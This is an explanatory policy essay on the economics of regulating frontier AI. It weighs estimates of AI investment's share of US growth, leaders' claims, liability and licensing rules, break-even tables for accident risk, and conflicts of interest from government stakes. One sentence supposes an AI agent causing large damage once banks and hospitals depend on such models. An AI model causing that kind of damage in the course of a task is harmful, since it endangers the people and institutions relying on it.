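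The SAFE AI draft more closely resembles the rules faced by the industries that declined. Its liability rule could expose developers to claims of any size, although they have more revenue to pay claims than Lederle earned from its vaccine. Barring lawsuits over older models would help developers less than a similar limit for older planes helped Cessna, because most models are out of use within a few years. A fund like the one for vaccines would help more if it were financed by a small charge on each developer's revenue and paired with a limit on what each company owes after a single accident.

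The draft's limits on capability growth could also tighten during construction, so a developer might order a data center under one limit and open it under a stricter one. Congress could reduce that risk by letting a company finish any training run it had started lawfully, except in an emergency. The company would still have no equivalent of the catalytic converter, because better testing would not let it exceed the limit.

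Weak demand contributed to the decline of both nuclear construction and small-aircraft manufacturing. AI doesn't have that problem now, because its revenue is growing fast. But utilities had also grown fast for decades when they ordered their reactors, and a combination of slower sales, fixed commitments and delay then ruined some of them. An AI developer with large computing contracts could face the same combination, and a slow licensing agency would then be much more dangerous to it than it would be today.

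## Does AI's economic size argue against regulating it?

AI companies invest enormous sums, but they have so far added only modestly to American economic growth, because most of the equipment they buy comes from abroad. The industry's size makes a bad rule more expensive, but it also increases the damage from a serious accident or a sudden collapse in investment. Size alone therefore does not determine whether a particular rule is worth having.

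### What leaders have said

In his September 14 post warning of bankruptcy, President Trump also predicted that "AI, and Data Centers, will be the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". He ranked them above oil, gold, diamonds and the internet, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. Two weeks later he told TIME that the country had "trillions of dollars being invested" because AI was "probably the biggest business there is". In the same answer, he said regulators could put companies out of business. "We're making a lot of money with that industry," he said later in the interview, as Anews reported. In April he had told Newsmax that AI would lead to "tremendous numbers of jobs".

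David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the economic argument most directly. In November 2025, he wrote on X, citing a Wall Street Journal report, that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth. He said that a reversal would risk a recession and that the country must not go backwards.

Some Democrats drew the opposite lesson from similar figures. Critics such as Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York thought the figures showed that the economy was dangerously dependent on AI, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. At a House hearing in November 2025, she compared the danger to the 2008 financial crisis and said Congress should not consider a bailout.

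### Four ways to measure the industry

Politicians can choose among several measures of AI's size, and each gives a different answer.

**Capital expenditure** is what companies spend on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets. It shows how much they are investing in AI but not what they earn from it. It also includes spending unrelated to AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) points out that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. Much of the rest served its warehouses and deliveries. But the figures can also miss data centers that a company leases instead of building.

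**Revenue** is what customers pay. Adding up several companies' revenues counts some money more than once. Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of AI services and pays $6 billion of that to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company pays $1 billion to a power company. The three companies' combined revenue is $17 billion, although customers bought only $10 billion of AI.

**Value added** avoids this by subtracting what each company buys from others. In the example, the developer adds $4 billion, the cloud company $5 billion and the power company $1 billion (ignoring the power company's own purchases). The total, $10 billion, is what counts toward GDP.

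**Stock value** is what investors think a company's future profits are worth. It can rise or fall by hundreds of billions of dollars in a day without any change in what the company produces. GDP doesn't include these gains and losses, though people who feel richer may spend more.

No official figure exists for AI's value added. *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, a letter from the San Francisco Federal Reserve, explains that American statistics have no standard category for AI companies. Economists have to estimate the total from broader categories such as software and computers, which also include ordinary office equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that companies that build AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's gross output. Gross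 output differs from value added because it is the value of everything an industry produces, without subtracting what the industry buys to produce it.

### How accurate are the leaders' claims?

"Trillions" is right if Trump meant commitments over many years. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, by Bloomberg's count. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, and not all of the money will go to the United States.

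Spending in a single year is much lower. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is as much as $740 billion, or about 2.4% of a $31 trillion economy, up from about $410 billion in 2025.

AI is a smaller business than health care by sales. Americans spent about $5.3 trillion on health care in 2024, while the leading AI developers each take in tens of billions of dollars a year.

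Trump's claim about the greatest engine in history is a forecast, so nobody can check it yet. Measured by investment as a share of GDP, though, AI may well be bigger than the early internet. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, expects the largest cloud companies' capital spending to reach 3.1% of GDP in 2027. This is above the peak of the late-1990s telecom boom, but less than half the 6.6% that home building reached in 2005, according to Asianet Newsable's *Apollo's Torsten Slok Says AI Capex Is Growing Nearly Twice As Fast*.

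Little evidence so far supports the promise that AI will create jobs. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effects on the labor market have been small and somewhat mixed. They also find only a small effect on productivity, and think older causes explain most of the recent improvement in American productivity.

### Why imported chips matter

GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians calculate it by adding exports to what households, businesses and governments spend, then subtracting imports. They subtract imports because the spending figures already include them, so an import does not by itself reduce GDP.

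The Spokesman-Review cites estimates that about three-quarters of the cost of an AI data center goes to computers, chips and other equipment. If a company builds a $1 billion data center in Ohio and imports all of that equipment, business investment rises by $1 billion and imports rise by $750 million. The project adds $250 million to American GDP, mostly for construction, and the other $750 million counts as production abroad.

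The company may earn a good return on the equipment later. When customers pay to use the data center, the value added counts toward American GDP, and sales to foreign customers count as exports. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes the data centers as indispensable for meeting worldwide demand for AI. But Trump and Sacks were talking about the investment, much of which boosts production in Asia first.

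### How the 2025 estimates fell

The most famous estimate came from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama. In September 2025 he calculated, without subtracting imports, that investment in information processing equipment and software had accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of that year. Furman warned that without the AI boom, growth would not have been close to zero, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more.

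Hannah Rubinton of the St. Louis Federal Reserve helped estimate that AI accounted for 39% of economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. She told The Spokesman-Review that this was probably the maximum, because it included software, computers and research that had nothing to do with AI. Others subtracted imported equipment and got much lower figures. Joseph Politano, who writes an economics newsletter, put AI's contribution at 0.2 percentage points of the year's 2.2% growth, or about a tenth. Goldman Sachs economists put it at "basically zero".

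Not everyone accepts such low figures. Gulf News' *IMF says AI could transform economic policy* reports that the International Monetary Fund estimated AI's contribution at half a percentage point. Joe Brusuelas, chief economist of the consulting firm RSM US, thought the skeptics were right about the details but missing something larger.

AI's share of growth is also an unstable measure. If AI investment adds one percentage point to growth, it accounts for 80% of growth when the economy expands by 1.25%, but 25% when the economy expands by 4%. In early 2025, companies were rushing to import goods before new tariffs, which distorted the growth figures. Rubinton thought this made AI look more important than it was, and said it was not "propping up the economy."

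Sacks's "half" was therefore within the range of estimates in November 2025, but estimates that account for imports are far lower. Anyone who still uses the early estimates to argue against regulation is relying on figures whose producers have since qualified them.

### The latest figures

The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate was 3.4%. According to Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026), which covered that first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%, chip imports surged, and home building fell by 3.3% as data centers crowded it out.

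The economist Menzie Chinn found in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that, after the revision, investment in computers and software added about as much as imports of computers and chips subtracted. Chinn's calculation leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, so AI's full contribution was probably larger.

Furman returned to the question in November with a different method. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), he used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate an economy without the data center boom. He found that the boom raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, which made people richer and more willing to spend, brought the total to about 0.6%. Unemployment was about 0.3 percentage points lower than it would have been. He cautioned that this was one model, and it leaves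 out any gains in productivity.

| Source | Period | AI's estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Furman's first estimate | First half of 2025 | 92% of growth, before subtracting imports |
| Rubinton | First nine months of 2025 | 39% of growth, probably a maximum |
| International Monetary Fund | 2025 | 0.5 percentage points of growth |
| Politano | 2025 | 0.2 points of growth |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | "Basically zero" |
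| Furman's simulation | Whole boom, to November 2026 | GDP 0.3% higher, or 0.6% with the stock boom |

Forecasts for 2027 show the same gap between spending and growth. Goldman Sachs expects annual spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to pass $900 billion by the end of 2026 and reach $1.4 trillion, nearly 4% of the economy, by the end of 2027. It expects this to add only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to growth in 2027, according to CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027*. The higher figure allows for chip investment that official statistics undercount. Statisticians understate AI's contribution if they subtract an imported chip from GDP but don't count the investment it was part of, so the lowest estimates may be too low.

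### The autumn fall in AI shares

On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. On December 4 the Nasdaq was still slightly below its November 5 level.

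Trump told CBS News on November 6 that "we have the highest stock market in history". By then, the Nasdaq had fallen well below the record it set a few weeks earlier.

Fear of regulation was only one of several explanations for the fall. Another was that companies were finding it harder to show that their AI spending paid off. On October 24 Slok wrote that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology industry, according to PYMNTS's *Apollo Says AI Has Shown 'Zero' Payoff Outside Tech* (2026). Meta's shares fell that month after the company said it would spend even more aggressively. In the third quarter it had spent $34.9 billion on capital projects and paid out $2.1 billion more cash than it took in.

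A week after the election, Goldman Sachs wrote that the result posed only limited risks to AI investment. It expected spending to grow by about half in 2027, the first year of the new Democratic Congress. Goldman was assessing the risk from tighter rules for data centers, not from a ban on new models, but its forecast does not suggest that it expected Congress to ruin the industry.

### What would the economy lose from a bad rule?

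Most of AI's measured contribution to the economy so far comes from construction, equipment and higher share prices. None of the three leading bills regulates data center construction, so they would reduce it only if they made investors expect lower profits from AI models. Local opposition is a more immediate obstacle. The New Republic reports that 75% of people in an August survey by the news site Heatmap opposed data centers in their own communities.

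If a badly written rule canceled a tenth of the four largest companies' planned spending for 2026, they would spend $74 billion less. If three-quarters of that money would have gone to imported equipment, American GDP would lose about $18.5 billion directly, or 0.06%. Other industries would make up part of the loss. Furman explains that the AI boom holds back housing by pushing up interest rates, so some of that housing would return if AI companies borrowed less. Carollo and colleagues add that demand from data centers has raised the prices of memory chips and other goods enough to increase inflation.

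Even if the direct loss to national GDP were small, canceled data center projects could severely hurt counties that depend on the revenue. According to The Next Web, Trump told TIME that data centers lower local taxes and that Loudoun County, Virginia, made $1.5 billion from them.

The argument from size is stronger when it concerns AI's future contribution to the economy. Carollo and colleagues think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and GDP figures for today's investment don't include those gains. If AI eventually adds half a percentage point a year to American economic growth, the resulting gain in annual output will increase by about $155 billion each year. A licensing law that permanently delayed these gains by 60 days would reduce output by about $25 billion a year, far more than audits could plausibly cost.

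This probably overstates the loss, because delaying a model does not delay every use of AI. Most firms do not yet use AI intensively or at all, and a hospital that is still learning to use last year's model loses little by waiting two months for the next one.

### What would it lose from an accident?

AI's economic size also makes accidents more damaging. If an AI agent disables a model that only a few software companies use, the damage is small, but it could be enormous once banks, hospitals and power companies depend on such models.

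Suppose a rule costs the economy $10 billion a year, including the benefits people lose while they wait for better models, and is meant to prevent an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. If the rule lowers the annual chance of that accident by one percentage point, for example from 3% to 2%, it prevents an expected loss of $10 billion a year and breaks even. The rule is worth having only if it lowers the chance by more than that.

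The general formula is simple. The necessary reduction in the yearly chance equals the rule's yearly cost divided by the damage it would prevent.

| Yearly cost of the rule | Damage from the accident | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | $1 trillion | 0.025 percentage points |
| $10 billion | $1 trillion | 1 point |
| $25 billion | $1 trillion | 2.5 points |
| $10 billion | $200 billion | 5 points |

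The top row is roughly what five developers would pay if each spent $50 million a year on staff, tests and audits. A rule with that cost would be worthwhile even if it prevented very little. The third row uses the cost of the 60-day delay above. To justify that cost, a licensing agency would have to achieve a reduction of 2.5 points, which is a lot to expect.

A reduction of one percentage point is also demanding, because the risk must be at least 1% a year to begin with. At a constant 1%, such a disaster would happen once a century on average. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a global Russian cyberattack in 2017, caused more than $10 billion in damage, so a $1 trillion accident would be about a hundred times as bad. Nobody has reliable figures for how likely such an accident is, or for how much any of the bills would help.

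But the example leaves out deaths, and it treats a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 billion. Most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, which is why they buy insurance.

The industry's size proves little by itself. Under the formula, if the industry doubles and both the cost of the rule and the damage from an accident also double, the necessary reduction stays the same. Growth strengthens the case for a rule whose cost stays roughly fixed while the possible damage grows, such as an audit, and weakens the case for a rule whose cost grows faster than the danger. A delay could be in the second group if better models brought large economic gains but no greater risk of disaster.

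### What if the boom collapses?

Sacks was right that a reversal could hurt the economy. Furman's simulation also applies in reverse, so if the data center boom ended and share prices lost their gains, the economy would lose about as much as it had gained, but faster. Slok calculates that AI investment is growing by about 0.85% of GDP a year, compared with 0.5% in the fastest phase of the housing boom, and could shrink as quickly.

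Earlier collapses had different effects. Slok says the end of the telecom boom contributed to the mildest recession since the Second World War. Home building fell from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3% at the end of 2008, and that recession was severe. Housing was a larger part of the economy than telecom, and its collapse also damaged the banks that had lent against homes. An AI collapse would be more dangerous if companies financed more of their data centers with debt.

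Regulation could start a collapse if it suddenly cut the revenue that lenders expect, as a strict limit on capabilities might. Phasing the rules in would reduce that risk. Regulation could also help prevent a collapse by averting a disastrous accident, which would frighten customers and might lead officials to shut down models in a hurry. The frontier bills would do little about the more ordinary danger that companies have built too many data centers. Financial regulators can limit how much banks lend to those companies, but that is a separate task from checking whether a model is safe.

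Size may also lead companies to expect a government rescue. If they think taxpayers will cover their losses, they have less reason to be careful, which is one reason governments regulate banks. In November 2025, Sacks ruled out a federal bailout for AI, writing that the country had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. This is a good answer to fears about a single company, but it also weakens the case against regulation, because a law that ruined one developer would not necessarily end the boom if rivals could replace it.

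### How the claims affect policy

When a president calls an industry the greatest economic engine in history, he signals to Congress that he is unlikely to sign a law he thinks would slow it. While Republicans control both chambers, that signal helps keep strict bills off the floor, even if he never vetoes one. Floor time is scarce, and his party's leaders have little reason to use it on a bill that would divide their members and then fail.

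From January, Democrats will decide which bills get a vote, and they may want to force a veto to show voters how the parties differ. Trump's statements will then matter most to the Republican senators whose votes a bill needs. A senator who might support compulsory audits has to consider whether Trump would call the vote an attack on economic growth.

Claims about AI's contribution to growth may already have influenced policy. Trump and Sacks both made them in November 2025, and the next month Trump signed his order against state AI laws. The revised estimates did not become widely known until the following February. The administration had already opposed state AI laws for months, however, so the timing does not prove that the growth figures caused the decision.

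Statements about regulation can also move share prices, as on September 14, when stocks slipped after the industry's leaders called for slower development. Politicians may then judge the policy by the share price, which is a poor guide because it reflects only what shareholders expect to gain or lose. Suppose a liability rule makes developers pay $10 billion to businesses that their agents have harmed. The developers' shares might fall by $10 billion, but the victims would be $10 billion better off, so the payment itself would not make the country as a whole poorer.

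### If the government owned part of the companies

Trump told TIME that he would not nationalize the AI laboratories. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He said the government had made about $60 billion on its 10% stake in Intel. In May he had told Fortune that he regretted asking for only 10% (Shontell, 2026, *An hour in the Oval Office with the CEO-in-Chief, President Trump*). OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5% stake in July, The Next Web notes, while Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing one.

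A government stake in AI companies would let taxpayers share in the industry's profits, which might make the public more willing to accept data centers. It would also give the government a reason to protect the companies it partly owned. If the government held 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, a halting order that cut the company's value by a tenth would lose the government $5 billion on paper. Blocking a rival's model could also raise the value of the government's stake.

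The government already has an interest in AI profits because it taxes them, but it taxes every company at the same rate. If it owned shares only in OpenAI and Anthropic, it would favor those two over Google, Meta and xAI.

The Intel deal shows how the conflict could arise. The Commerce Department holds the shares, and all three leading bills would put the new AI regulator in that department. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A stake in OpenAI on the same terms would give the Commerce Department a financial interest in the company but hardly any influence over its safety practices.

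Congress could reduce the conflict by giving any shares to a separate fund and forbidding its managers to discuss them with the regulator. Requiring a judge to approve any halting order, as Anthropic's draft does, would also help. Neither measure would remove the president's interest in announcing a profit.

### Officials who own AI shares

Trump's financial disclosures for 2026 show that he spent millions of dollars on shares in Oracle, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Alphabet, according to The New Republic. All of these companies have a stake in how Congress treats AI. The disclosures can't show why Trump holds his views on AI, and he has political reasons to favor the industry even without the shares. But he would gain personally if his opposition to a bill raised the companies' value.

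Sacks has faced similar questions. An ethics waiver allowed him to advise on AI policy while keeping some AI investments. In November 2025, The New York Times counted at least 449 holdings in companies with ties to AI. Sacks rejected the newspaper's suggestion that he had used his position to benefit himself.

The main federal conflict-of-interest law makes it a crime for executive branch officials to work on matters in which they have a financial interest, unless their holdings are small or they receive a waiver. It does not apply to the president, the vice president or members of Congress, who generally have to disclose their investments but can keep them. Under the July FRONTIER bill, a Commerce Secretary who owned many Nvidia or Alphabet shares might have to sell them or stay out of a decision to halt a model. The president could keep such shares and still dismiss the Secretary over that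 decision.
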